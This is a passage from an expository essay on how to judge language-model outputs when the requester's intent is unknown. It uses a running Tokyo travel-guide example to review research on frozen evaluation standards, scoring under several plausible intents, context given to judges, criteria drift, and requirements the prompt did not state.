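With the model's criteria, people did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test didn't include people judging without criteria, so it can't show how many of their mistakes the criteria caused, but it shows that a capable judge can't make up for a poor standard. Fixing the standard before seeing any output keeps evaluators from bending it towards an output they like, but also keeps them from correcting it when an output is plainly good.

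Gemini-3-Flash judged outputs more accurately with a few human criteria than with many model-generated ones. It chose the preferred output 75.4% of the time with two of the human criteria, drawn at random, and 85.3% with eight. With model-generated criteria, its accuracy stayed near 57%, however many sets it sampled. A reference document therefore doesn't have to be exhaustive to be useful, which matters because writing one takes time. Zhang and colleagues say that relying on experts limited the size of their benchmark.

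For the Tokyo prompt, though, this procedure would miss much of what Peng's requester wants. The experts had only the request, so they couldn't know that the guide is for professionals in their twenties and thirties. If one expert had guessed it, the reviewer would have removed it for lack of agreement. The study supports having skilled people write the standard without seeing the outputs under comparison. It didn't test documents that record what a particular person said they wanted.

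### Frozen requirements in coding sessions

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) came closer to that in *PersonaCodeBench*, although their users are fictional. They paired each existing programming task with a user profile, such as a shop owner who can't install software or a student who needs explanations, and derived extra requirements for the task from that profile. For example, a first-time contributor to a project may want the agent to keep its changes separate from existing work and report its test results accurately.

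Four things were fixed for every requirement before any agent started: its content, the conditions for revealing it, the evidence that counts and the conditions for accepting the work. A language model plays the user and reveals the requirements during the conversation, but it isn't allowed to invent new ones. An agent passes only if its code works and it has met all the mandatory extra requirements.

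Wang and colleagues separate three things that a single score would combine. Specification coverage is whether the frozen text contains everything on record about the task. Delivery fidelity is whether each requirement reached the agent unchanged and on time. Fulfilment is whether the agent met it. If a Tokyo guide has no cost table, the table may be missing from the frozen text, the requirement may not have reached the agent, or the agent may have ignored it. Only the last is the agent's failure, and a judge who sees only the frozen text and the guide can't tell which happened.

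Comparing texts is a partial check on coverage and delivery. In one group of 45 tasks, the simulated user is supposed to paste the complete original problem report at its second turn. Wang and colleagues inspected 60 completed sessions and found the full text at that turn in every one. They don't claim the same for every requirement in the benchmark, because some messages are free-form and checking them takes judgment.

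Fulfilment is harder to assess, even with the acceptance conditions fixed. Two software engineers reviewed 148 of the automatic verdicts, and a separate process settled their disagreements. The automatic verdicts matched the outcome of this review 71.0% of the time, after correction for how the sample was drawn. The engineers agreed with 89.2% of the automatic judge's "satisfied" verdicts, but the judge passed only 74.5% of the requirements they considered satisfied, so an agent could do what the user wanted and still be marked as failing.

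Of the 874 runs in which the code passed the original tests, 179 (20.5%) failed the added requirements. In one of these, the user was a manager, and the agent reported that its checks had passed but didn't list what the manager could do and would see in each scenario. The 20.5% figure is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues aimed to select tasks that a reference agent could solve in their original form but failed with the added user. The figure also includes any mistakes by the judge.

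### A faithful judge and a wrong document

Suppose the parents travelling in August sent the Tokyo prompt and the evaluator never asked them about it. The evaluator assumes a typical first-time visitor and writes the document above. A colleague finds no contradictions in it, and its hash is on record before any model runs. The judge applies every line correctly and picks the short spring guide. The parents get no child fares and no plan for the heat, and only asking them could have prevented this.

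Results that look right don't confirm the document either. Keller and colleagues point out that if judges reach nearly the same verdicts with a generated statement as with the original, the two don't necessarily express the same need. Judges would prefer the short guide to the family guide whether the document described first-time visitors in spring or first-time visitors in any season. Their verdicts would differ on a guide full of advice on autumn leaves, but a test without such a guide wouldn't show the difference. Wang and colleagues treat meeting the frozen requirements as a stand-in for satisfying a user, and say that whether real users would be satisfied needs separate validation.

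Asking the person what they want solves the problem only if they can answer, and they may not know until they have read a guide. When nobody can ask, an evaluator could write the standard for the blogger or for the parents, and writing it before seeing any output doesn't make that choice less arbitrary.

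## Judging one output under several possible intents

In the third view, an evaluator who can't ask who sent the Tokyo prompt should list the plausible intents, including the blogger's and the parents', have the judge score the output under each, and report the scores together.

Researchers who test search engines have long done something similar for short queries. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) gives the example of "jaguar". If most people who type it want the car brand, the search engine may fill the page with cars and show nothing useful to people who wanted the animal, and a judge who considered only the car brand would miss this.

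### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose the Tokyo prompt has three plausible senders, and we add a third guide to the short one and the family one. This general guide covers the main sights, with half a page on travelling with children and a few lines on each season. The scores out of 10 and the plausibilities in the table are invented.

| Intent | Plausibility | Short guide | Family guide | General guide |
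|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time visitors aged 25–35, in spring | 0.60 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Parents with two small children, in August | 0.25 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| A couple on their third visit, in autumn | 0.15 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Weighted average** | | 6.75 | 4.95 | 5.85 |
| **Worst case** | | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Intents served (score of 6 or more)** | | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The weighted average multiplies each score by the plausibility of its intent and adds the results. For the short guide, that is 0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 6.75. The worst case is the lowest score in the column. The share of intents served is the fraction of intents under which the guide is good enough, so it requires a threshold score for "good enough".

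The short guide has the best average, but the general guide scores better on the other two measures. These results depend on choices the evaluator could easily have changed. If all three intents were equally plausible, the general guide would also have the best average, at 5.67 against the short guide's 5.33. If the threshold were 7, the general guide would serve nobody. The evaluator should therefore set the plausibilities and the threshold before seeing any scores, for the same reason that others want the whole standard written down by then. They should also publish the score for each intent, so that a reader who expects more parents can recalculate.

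Averaging relevance across users can give a higher score to an output that fails a large minority. In an example from Takehi and colleagues, 51% of users have one intent and 49% have another, and each search result is relevant to only one of the two. If a page has room for two results, its average relevance is 0.51 when both are for the majority and 0.50 when there is one for each group. The higher-scoring page is useless to 49% of users.

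The worst case has the opposite flaw, because an intent with a probability of one in a million can decide the result. Takehi and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to average over only the worst-served fraction of users, β. They measure each user's loss, meaning how far the output falls short of a target, usually the best result possible for that intent. With β = 1 this is the average loss over everyone, and as β approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. With β = 0.4 and a target of 10 for every intent, the short guide's worst-served users are the parents and the couple, and their average loss is

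(0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 6) / 0.4 ≈ 6.6

The general guide's figure is about 4.4. In tests on search queries and film ratings, ranking results to reduce this loss cut it by up to 33%, while lowering average relevance by as little as 2%. However, it is harder to serve each group separately in a 1,300-word guide than on a page of search results, which can include a link for each group.

Evaluators can also combine the measures. The survey *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) describes a family of scores that add the share of intents covered to a plausibility-weighted measure of relevance, with a parameter that sets the weight of each part. It also notes that one output generally can't be ideal for every intent, so even an excellent guide will normally fall short of a perfect average.

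### How Contextualized Evaluations added context

Malaviya and colleagues applied the idea of plausible users to language models. They represent a context as follow-up questions and the user's answers, as if the model had asked before replying. For the five-day Swiss trip from Basel, the questions cover budget (economy, mid-range or luxury), activities (outdoor, cultural, historical or relaxing) and travel companions (none, a partner, family or friends).

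GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each labeled the 3,580 sampled queries by whether a useful answer required context. When a model labeled a query as needing context, it also wrote up to ten questions with possible answers. The experiments used the 1,881 queries that all three models labeled as needing context. For each of these, Malaviya and colleagues randomly chose one model's questions and kept only those that all three models labeled important. Queries had 9.32 questions on average.

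They then asked 251 people to check the contexts for 154 of the queries, with three people per query. By majority vote, these people judged about 76% of the questions important, and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse (each answer would call for a different response) and 75% complete. They therefore rejected roughly a quarter of the questions that three models had unanimously approved. An answer set counted as realistic if someone could plausibly give each of the answers, even if few people would.

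For the main experiment, GPT-4o picked one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent with each other, so each query had a single imagined user. The experiment shows how much a context can change a verdict, but only one later analysis in the study scores an output under several intents, as the Tokyo table does.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings:

| Setting | Do the tested models see the context? | Does the judge? |
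|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | No | No |
| Implicit context discovery | No | Yes |
| Adaptive evaluation | Yes | Yes |

The study doesn't include the fourth combination, in which the tested models see the context and the judge doesn't, so it can't fully separate the effect of showing the context to the models from the effect of showing it to the judge.

### Agreement between judges, and their reasons

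The language-model judges compared outputs for all 1,881 queries. People judged 100 examples for each pair of models in each setting. Three people rated each example, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

Adding context raised agreement by 2.7 to 10.9 percentage points among model judges and by 2.7 to 8.7 points among people. All six gains for model judges were statistically significant. Only one of the six gains for people was significant, and it came from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B when the tested models also had the context.

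Agreement here means the percentage of judges who sided with the majority, which is high even when judges choose at random. Three people choosing randomly between two outputs would average 75% agreement, and five models would average about 69%. Allowing ties lowers these figures somewhat. Without context, agreement was 66–71% among people and 64–73% among the model judges, so they may have agreed little more than they would by chance. This supports the claim that judging without context is ill-posed, although higher agreement does not necessarily mean a better standard.

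Agreement was even higher, at 77–83%, on examples where one output satisfied more of the context than the other. The paper attributes these figures to people, but the baseline given for them exactly matches the model judges' results, so it is unclear whose agreement they describe.

Context also changed the reasons judges gave. GPT-4o sorted their written reasons into surface-level ones, such as tone, length and formatting, and content-level ones, such as correctness and relevance. With context, the share of surface-level reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

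Adding context also changed the judges' task. Model judges without context were simply asked which response was better, while those with context were told to check every follow-up answer, choose the response that incorporated more of them, and mention the relevant ones in the justification. GPT-4o counted adherence to the context as a content-level reason, so a judge could produce the shift toward content-level reasons just by following instructions. Human judges given the context had to mark whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before choosing. Some of the gain in agreement may come from these checks rather than from knowing the user.

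### GPT-4o's win rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash

The table gives the percentage of wins for each model in a pair. The rest are ties, and examples with no majority verdict don't count.

| Pair | Judges | Nobody sees context | Only the judge does | Judge and tested models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39.07 / 53.00 | 53.69 / 46.04 | 68.05 / 31.79 |
| | People | 40.24 / 48.78 | 40.86 / 50.54 | 52.75 / 32.97 |
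| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47.36 / 47.07 | 44.86 / 54.57 | 75.29 / 24.49 |
| | People | 58.75 / 37.50 | 45.88 / 36.47 | 55.55 / 24.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55.16 / 39.16 | 46.65 / 52.91 | 63.89 / 35.93 |
| | People | 38.82 / 54.12 | 36.67 / 50.00 | 49.43 / 34.48 |

With model judges, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 39.07% to 53.69% when only the judges received context. The tested models received just the bare query in both settings, so this 14.6-point gain, which reversed the ranking, came from the judges' new information and instructions. When the tested models received the context too, GPT-4o's win rate rose another 14.4 points, to 68.05%. The judges' information and instructions stayed the same in this step, so the gain reflects GPT-4o adapting its answers better than its rival did.

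About half of the total rise therefore came from the judges. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might have credited all 29 points to GPT-4o's ability to use context.

Giving people the context, by contrast, moved GPT-4o's win rate by only 0.6 points, from 40.24% to 40.86%, and they still preferred Gemini. Nearly all of the change came when the tested models received the context, which raised GPT-4o's win rate to 52.75%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check constraints one by one and so magnify small differences, whereas people are more willing to call two adequate answers a tie. The model judges declared ties in 7.92% of cases without context and in less than 0.3% with it.

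The human figures are imprecise because each setting had at most 100 examples. Chance alone could move a win rate by ten points between two settings, so people may have responded to the context more than the 0.6-point difference suggests, and the later 12-point rise may be partly due to chance. The model judges' figures are much more precise. The other two pairs show the same sensitivity, since giving the context only to the model judges reversed the order in both.

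All six tested models date from 2024, so the rankings are of little use today. The finding that the figures change with what the judge knows is more lasting, although the effect may be weaker or stronger with current judges.

### Who a default answer suits

Malaviya and colleagues scored single outputs under several intents to find out which users a model's default answers suit. They started with 23,935 queries and twelve attributes of a user or answer, such as age, income, expertise and preferred length. For each attribute, they chose up to 1,000 queries where it mattered but the query didn't reveal it. GPT-4o answered these queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer's relevance from 1 to 5 for every value of the attribute. For age, one answer would get separate ratings for children, teenagers, young adults, middle-aged adults and seniors.

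GPT-4o's default answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit Western readers, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. In the Tokyo case, these readers resemble the blogger's audience.

To check the automatic ratings, people rated the answers to 75 of the queries, 25 for each of three attributes. The human and automatic ratings had a correlation of 0.651 for age, 0.531 for culture and 0.276 for income. The finding about income is therefore the weakest, and Malaviya and colleagues say they would need stronger correlations to be confident in the overall pattern. The study also used only one model to write the answers and one to rate them.

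In a second analysis, GPT-4o received the attribute and wrote a new answer for each value. The analysis measured the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, so ratings of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 gave a gap of 3. Gaps were larger for length, level of detail, gender and age. The gap shows how unequally a model serves users but doesn't measure quality, since a model that earned a 2 from everyone would have a gap of zero.

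Unequal service matters most when bad advice can cause harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and financial questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Healthcare and finance professionals created the profiles of these particular users.

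The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. If vulnerable users were a small group, a plausibility-weighted average could hide the danger to them, so it is better here to focus on the worst-served users.

Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the user to the prompt. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score from a judge given the user's profile rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without it. The judge therefore still needed the profile even when the tested model had more information about the user. But nobody compared o3's ratings with those of experts, and a profile full of risks might lead a judge to mark down almost any advice. The study also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each theme,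 so it can't estimate how many real users are at risk.

### Questions with several annotated readings

Short factual questions make it easier to check an output under each intent. AmbigQA is a collection of real Google searches, and annotators found the possible readings of each one and their answers. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two answers, Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour.

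In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) used 1,832 of these questions to test a method they call belief-augmented generation. A model answers the same question ten times, then receives all ten answers and decides whether to reply, decline or ask the user what they meant. Asking is usually best if the ten answers reflect different readings of the question.

Baan and colleagues first tested how often the models were right when they answered directly. They marked each answer against one randomly chosen annotated reading, and then against all the annotated readings, counting a match with any of them as correct. They also had the models answer a version of the question that spelled out the chosen reading.

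| Model | One reading | Any reading | One reading, spelled out in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 75.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 52.4% | 42.8% |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 44.8% | 36.3% |

Scoring an output against one randomly chosen reading of the request is roughly like averaging its scores across all readings, treating each as equally plausible. Accepting any reading gives the output its best-case score, the opposite of the worst case in the Tokyo table. This avoids penalizing a sensible answer to an unclear question, but a model that always answered the most common reading could score perfectly and never help users who meant something else.

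A low score under one intent may mean that the model lacked the knowledge to answer, not that it assumed a different user. As the last column shows, spelling out the reading raised Gemini's score by 9.6 points but Qwen's by only 2.7, and Baan and colleagues conclude that some models don't know the answers.

With belief-augmented generation, Gemini scored between 68.4% and 69.8% against one reading of the question, depending on how the instructions were worded. It scored about the same when the question stated that reading, although the belief-augmented figures exclude questions it declined to answer. A second model played the user and answered any clarifying questions.

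Baan and colleagues instructed the judge, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, to treat the annotated answer as authoritative. They checked 30 of its verdicts by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the chosen reading was about who played the girl in the 2003 film. The tested model took the question to be about the characters in the story and made that clear in its answer. The judge ignored the annotated answer and accepted the model's.

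The judge was wrong by the rules of the test, but Baan and colleagues find the answer hard to fault, because it took the more obvious reading and a real user could have seen the misunderstanding and asked again. The judge had in effect replaced the assigned intent with the one it treated as most likely. If it did the same with the Tokyo guides, it could fill in the parents' row with judgments made for the young professionals, and the table would still look complete.

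### Imagined users and bland guides

The users in these studies may not resemble real ones. Annotators found AmbigQA's readings on Wikipedia, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can now recover what the original searchers meant. Language models can also invent readings. Some of the tested models named different actors for the same role across ten answers and attributed the difference to film adaptations that don't exist. An evaluator who asks a model to list possible intents may get similarly invented ones, and the list may still omit the real one. For example, the three rows for the Tokyo guide don't include a teacher planning a school trip.

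Listing every kind of traveller isn't practical either. The three questions about the Swiss trip have three, four and four possible answers, which already makes 48 combinations. An evaluator has to select a few, and that selection can be as arbitrary as choosing one intent, though others can see and dispute it more easily.

The plausibilities are even harder to justify. None of the checks on the synthetic contexts measured how common each kind of user is. Takehi and colleagues warn that a language model's estimates may be biased and need checking against search logs or human judgments. When they added random errors to the plausibilities, every ranking method served the worst-off users less well, but the method designed to protect them still did best. Evaluators who are unsure of their weights therefore have some reason to focus on the worst-served intents.

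That focus strengthens another objection, which is that combining scores rewards bland answers. Suppose a specialised guide scores 9 under one intent and 3 under all others, while a bland guide scores 6 under every intent. If the first intent has plausibility *p*, the specialised guide's average is

9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p*

This exceeds 6 only when *p* is above one half. The bland guide therefore has the better average score unless one intent is more likely than all the others together, and it has the better worst-case score whenever *p* is below 1. None of these studies tests whether such scoring leads evaluators to prefer blander outputs, but the arithmetic makes it a reasonable worry.

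A bland guide that covers the basics and has a short section for families may work well for someone who gave no details, especially if they can ask for more. The evaluator can still avoid rewarding mediocrity by setting a high score threshold and counting the intents for which each guide meets it. At a threshold of 7, the specialised guide serves one intent and the bland guide serves none.

Another solution is to give each tested model the intents one at a time and have it write a separate guide for each, as in the adaptive setting. No guide then has to be a compromise, and a model that writes the same bland text for everyone will score below one that adapts. But this tests how a model responds to a stated intent, and the blogger and the parents both sent the short prompt, which doesn't state one.

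## The view that only the person who asked can settle the standard

In the fourth view, only the blogger or parents who asked for a Tokyo guide can say whether it suits their blog or family. Nobody else has direct access to what they want, so anyone who infers an intent, writes it down or lists several possible ones is working from indirect evidence. People also often discover what they want by seeing a response. The blogger may ask for a cost table and realise only on reading it that a single total doesn't help readers who budget by the day. Even the blogger's own account of what they want may therefore be incomplete until they have read some guides.

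### The user as the only check on a specification

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) considers the programming request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want every repeated number removed entirely, leaving 1, 3, 4. A programmer can write either reading as a precise specification and test code against it, but no test of the code shows which reading the user meant. Lahiri concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source that can determine whether something is correct.

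People other than the user can still find some faults. Expert reviewers had labelled as strong one specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, without repeats, so an empty result would always pass. An automatic check caught the mistake by testing whether the specification rejected wrong outputs. But the check relies on examples of right outputs, and someone has to confirm that the user would agree with them.

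Lahiri also describes TiCoder, which generates several programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. A user who wants the shared elements of the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] might reject the answer [2, 2], and TiCoder would then discard the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The tasks came from programming benchmarks, so the developers were probably checking code against someone else's intent. Still, the method would suit a blogger who can't list every requirement but can say which of two short itineraries is closer to what they want.

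### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. GPT-4 then writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a language-model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

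Nine practitioners experienced in building such systems each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. They started with a prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Seven participants began with criteria and two by grading outputs. One of the seven said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

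Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of drift in the same five people. The participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two of them had required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of them be proper nouns.

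People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can only find those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging some outputs.

People may use the same words for a criterion but want different things. Two participants both ruled out hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore #Nike and the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # character, and it matched only the second participant's grades.

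A separate test in the paper suggests that people should at least help choose the criteria. The researchers labelled product descriptions as good or bad and also set EvalGen's criteria. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. On medical calls, both systems caught 33% of the bad summaries.

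The user study is good evidence that evaluators' criteria change, but weaker evidence that people discover their own intent. The researchers supplied the task because the participants' own data might be confidential, and only three participants changed the prompt. So most were grading outputs they had no personal use for. It is also unclear how many of the changes were discoveries. The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised that the strict rule was pointless, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

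### Learning, or a reaction to particular outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared people's criteria before and after they saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had sought help with their diet or their studies. Each person wrote criteria for three requests, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, first from the prompt alone and then from three models' answers to it. Five language models went through the same two steps.

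People wrote about as many criteria after reading the answers as before. Some of the later criteria corrected mistakes. For example, a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. Others described what an answer already did. After one answer opened with a verdict on a food product, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether the product was an ideal choice.

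The dietitians also focused on different things after reading the answers. Beforehand, they wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be, and afterwards they wrote 4.2 on average. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The later figures count only new and revised criteria, so the dietitians may well have kept their earlier ones.

Experts, lay people and language models also became more alike in the second step, because they all wrote criteria about features of the answers in front of them. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they saw genuine criteria drift or something like overfitting, where a machine-learning model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their study can't settle this, since everyone read the same answers. If half the dietitians had read different answers and arrived at the same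 new criteria, learning would be a better explanation than overfitting.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, and having them review outputs later if resources allow. They think lay users can set criteria after reading outputs, because a lay user's role is to react to what they receive. Szymanski and colleagues cite advice to teachers to write rubrics before reading students' work. In the EvalGen study, Shankar and colleagues use teaching to make the opposite point, that instructors update their rubrics as they find common errors.

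Another way to separate learning from reaction is to test whether criteria drawn from one set of texts predict a person's reactions to another set. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, ran this test on comments attached to particular passages. A language model read comments on a training set of documents and wrote a rubric to explain them. A model then used the rubric to predict the comment on a given passage, and a judge scored its match with the actual comment from 0 to 10. After ten rounds of revision, the researchers selected the best version on a second set of documents and tested it on a third.

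| | All nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 |
| First rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 |
| Revised rubric | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 |

Only the research proposals and essays had naturally written comments. In the other seven tasks, a language model had generated the comments from existing criteria, which probably made the criteria easier to recover. The average gain from using the revised rubric instead of none was about 2.4 points on those seven tasks, compared with 0.4 on the proposals and 0.7 on the essays. One reviewer wrote all the proposal comments, so the proposals were the closest test of learning a single person's standard. Their gain was the smallest of the nine tasks and about the same size as the variation between repeated runs.

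The revised rubric did include some things left out of the first, such as the reviewer's objection to literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. So other people can learn part of someone's standard from that person's reactions, but these results don't support replacing the person. Yoshida and colleagues also relied on a language-model judge and say that its agreement with people on this task needs further checking.

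### When someone else does the judging

Much evaluation research relies on judges who never made the request. Researchers who test search engines have studied how much this matters. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared "gold" judges, who were experts and had created the search topics, with "silver" judges, who were experts but hadn't created the topics, and "bronze" judges, who weren't experts and hadn't created the topics.

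Agreement between the groups was low, and switching groups changed the search systems' scores and rankings slightly but consistently. Two published abstracts of the paper differ on how serious this is. According to Microsoft's version, bronze judges may not be able to replace the others. According to NIST's version, listed under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they may be able to, with some caution. In both, the people who created the topics are the preferred judges.

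Earlier work was more reassuring about rankings. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) found that systems kept nearly the same order when different assessors judged the documents, even though the assessors often disagreed. In one collection, two assessors agreed on only 42–49% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. Yet rankings based on different assessors' judgments had an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For a question-answering test, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average tau of 0.963 between rankings that each used one judge's verdict per answer.

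Stable rankings don't show that single judgments are right, because a ranking averages over many of them. Suppose model A satisfies 70 of 100 people and model B satisfies 50, and an outside judge gets 30% of the verdicts on each model wrong at random. The expected numbers of approved outputs are:

A: 70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3 = 58

B: 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.3 = 50

Model A still wins, although the judge is wrong about 30 people for each model. The comparison works only if the mistakes don't favour either model. If outsiders like long guides and model B writes them, B could win. Bailey and colleagues observed consistent differences, which suggests that outsiders' mistakes don't cancel out completely.

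Someone choosing a model for thousands of users may accept that risk, but the blogger has only one guide to accept or reject and no others to average it with. The assessors in the retrieval studies also worked from written topics, which suggests that people can still disagree about what meets an intent after it has been put into words.

The person who asked can be wrong too. If the blogger approves a guide that sends readers to a closed museum, the blogger is wrong by their own standard, and a stranger who checks the opening hours can catch the mistake. In the nutrition tasks, lay users focused on clear presentation, while the dietitians noticed diets they considered harmful. The person who asked decides what the guide is for, but others may be better at checking whether it serves that purpose.

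### Pilot, revise and freeze

People who write standards in advance can accept criteria drift and still keep most of their method. They can let the requester revise the standard while reading a pilot set of outputs, and save each version with the reason for the change. They can then freeze the standard and use it to score fresh outputs.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that supports part of this. Mainly to save money, users refine their criteria on a subset of the outputs before applying them to the whole dataset. In a study of 15 practitioners, participants made their criteria more specific, changed their own judgments and switched to different AI judges. Any of these changes can bring a person and an AI judge into agreement, so an evaluator needs a record of what changed and why. To compare models fairly, the evaluator should also leave the subset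 out of the final score, because the criteria already fit those outputs.

For the Tokyo guide, the record might look like this:

| Proposed change | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Give costs per day as well as in total | Readers set a daily budget, and one pilot guide gave only a total | Accepted, version 2 |
| Say which sights need advance booking | First-time visitors could otherwise miss them | Accepted, version 3 |
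| Open with a morning walk in Asakusa | The blogger enjoyed one guide's opening | Rejected |

The accepted changes follow from what the readers need, so they should apply to any guide. The Asakusa rule would mostly reward guides that resemble one pilot output. The blogger could still insist on it, but the record would show where it came from. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people a variety of tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific, and varied pilot guides could help for the same reason. If every pilot guide were poor, the blogger might settle for less than a good model could produce.

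The blogger can keep reading small batches until a new batch leads to no changes in the standard. The evaluator can then test whether the revisions helped by asking the blogger to choose between pairs of new guides without consulting the standard. If the blogger learned something from the pilot, version 3 should predict those choices better than version 1. None of the studies above reports this test with people judging outputs they had requested for themselves.

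This procedure answers the objection that a standard written in advance can't reflect what people learn from outputs. It still guards against changing the standard to suit a favoured output, but it takes up the requester's time.

### If the intent changes with every output

Freezing the standard works only if changes to it eventually slow down, and Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do. They argue that people adapt their criteria to whatever the model produces, so replacing the model can make the criteria drift again. They compare this to courts, which never fully settle their standards as new cases arrive. But their sessions were too short to show whether criteria settle with time.

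Suppose one of the tested models writes a guide built around food markets, and the blogger then decides that the whole blog should be about food. The frozen standard still gives valid scores for the blogger's original intent, but those scores are little help in choosing a guide now. Rewriting the standard and rescoring the same guides would favour the food guide that inspired the change.

An evaluator could drop the shared standard and randomly assign many requesters to different models. Each person would work with one model until finished, then say whether they got what they wanted. The evaluator could compare the models' average ratings even if every person had a different intent and changed it while working. This would take many people, and it would measure satisfaction with the whole session rather than the quality of any one guide. A model could also earn high ratings by lowering people's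 expectations, which may be what happened to the participants who decided that "most" proper nouns would do.

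## Whether a standard may demand what the prompt did not say

Suppose the blogger's final standard requires spring advice, a cost table and no more than 1,500 words. The tested model still receives only a one-line request for a five-day Tokyo guide. It writes 2,000 good words with no table and nothing about the season, and the judge marks it down on all three points. Evaluators disagree about whether that is fair.

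One side says a standard may demand what the prompt did not say, because people go to experts partly for help with needs they didn't think to mention. A lawyer who answers a client's question correctly but doesn't mention that the filing deadline is Friday has done a bad job.

The other side points out that even a highly skilled model could not have known the blog's word limit. A standard full of such demands partly measures luck. It may also reward long answers, which meet more unstated requirements by accident. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, found that longer reports from two of three deep research agents tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. They think this is mainly because longer reports cover more of the criteria.

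### Inferable, private and arbitrary requirements

The two sides usually have different requirements in mind. It helps to sort them by where they come from:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Tokyo example |
|---|---|---|
| Inferable | A competent reader would expect it from the prompt alone | The attractions are open to visitors |
| Private | Only this user knows it | The readers will travel in spring |
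| Arbitrary | The author of the standard chose it, and the user has no view | The first day starts in Asakusa |

A model makes a mistake when it misses a requirement it could have inferred. If it misses one that only the blogger knew, the guide is less useful to the blogger, but the model isn't at fault. The standard should not include arbitrary requirements.

To sort the requirements in a draft standard, an evaluator can show the prompt to several competent people who haven't seen the standard or any outputs, and ask them what a good answer must do. The requirements most of them mention are inferable. The evaluator then asks the user about the rest. Those the user wants are private, and those the user doesn't care about are arbitrary. When nobody can reach the user, the evaluator can't tell private requirements from arbitrary ones.

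A writer can partly infer some requirements. A competent writer knows that the season affects a trip to Tokyo, even without knowing that the blog's readers will travel in spring. So it is fair to expect the guide to say which season it assumes, or to mention what changes during the year. The standard can require the model to notice that information is missing without requiring it to guess that information.

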